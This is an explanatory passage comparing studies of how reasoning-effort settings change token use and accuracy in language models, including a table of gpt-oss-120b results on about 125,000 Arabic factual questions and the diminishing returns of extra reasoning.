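In the arithmetic results for gpt-oss, the effort setting looks like a ceiling, since it hardly changed how much the models wrote on simple sums. In Sun and colleagues' study, it looks more like a multiplier, because costs rose sharply with effort even on tasks where low effort was enough. The multiplier wasn't fixed, however, and varied widely between models and sets of tasks. Sun and colleagues calculated it only for tasks that a model solved at every effort level, so their study doesn't show whether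 it is the same for harder tasks. DeepSeek's measurements for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash come closer to testing this, and the multiplier was similar on AIME (2.5) and the much harder MathArena Apex (3.0).

The two studies used different models, but the effort level doesn't always act as a ceiling in gpt-oss either. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b roughly 125,000 factual questions in Arabic at three effort levels.

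| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 17.9% |
| Medium | 370 | 21.6% |
| High | 1,499 | 23.8% |

The model wrote 18 times as much on these questions at high effort as at low effort. Arithmetic may differ because a simple sum is clearly finished once the model has the result, whereas a model that fails to recall a fact can keep generating attempts.

The extra tokens also had diminishing returns. Each additional correct answer took about 7,800 more reasoning tokens when going from low to medium effort, and about 51,000 when going from medium to high. The true figure for high effort may be higher, because nearly half of the responses at that setting reached the 8,000-token limit while the model was still reasoning, and the table leaves out questions without a valid answer. On facts that the model didn't know, more than 99% of the reasoning was wasted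 at every effort level. By the marginal-value rule, those questions should get almost no reasoning, however hard they are.
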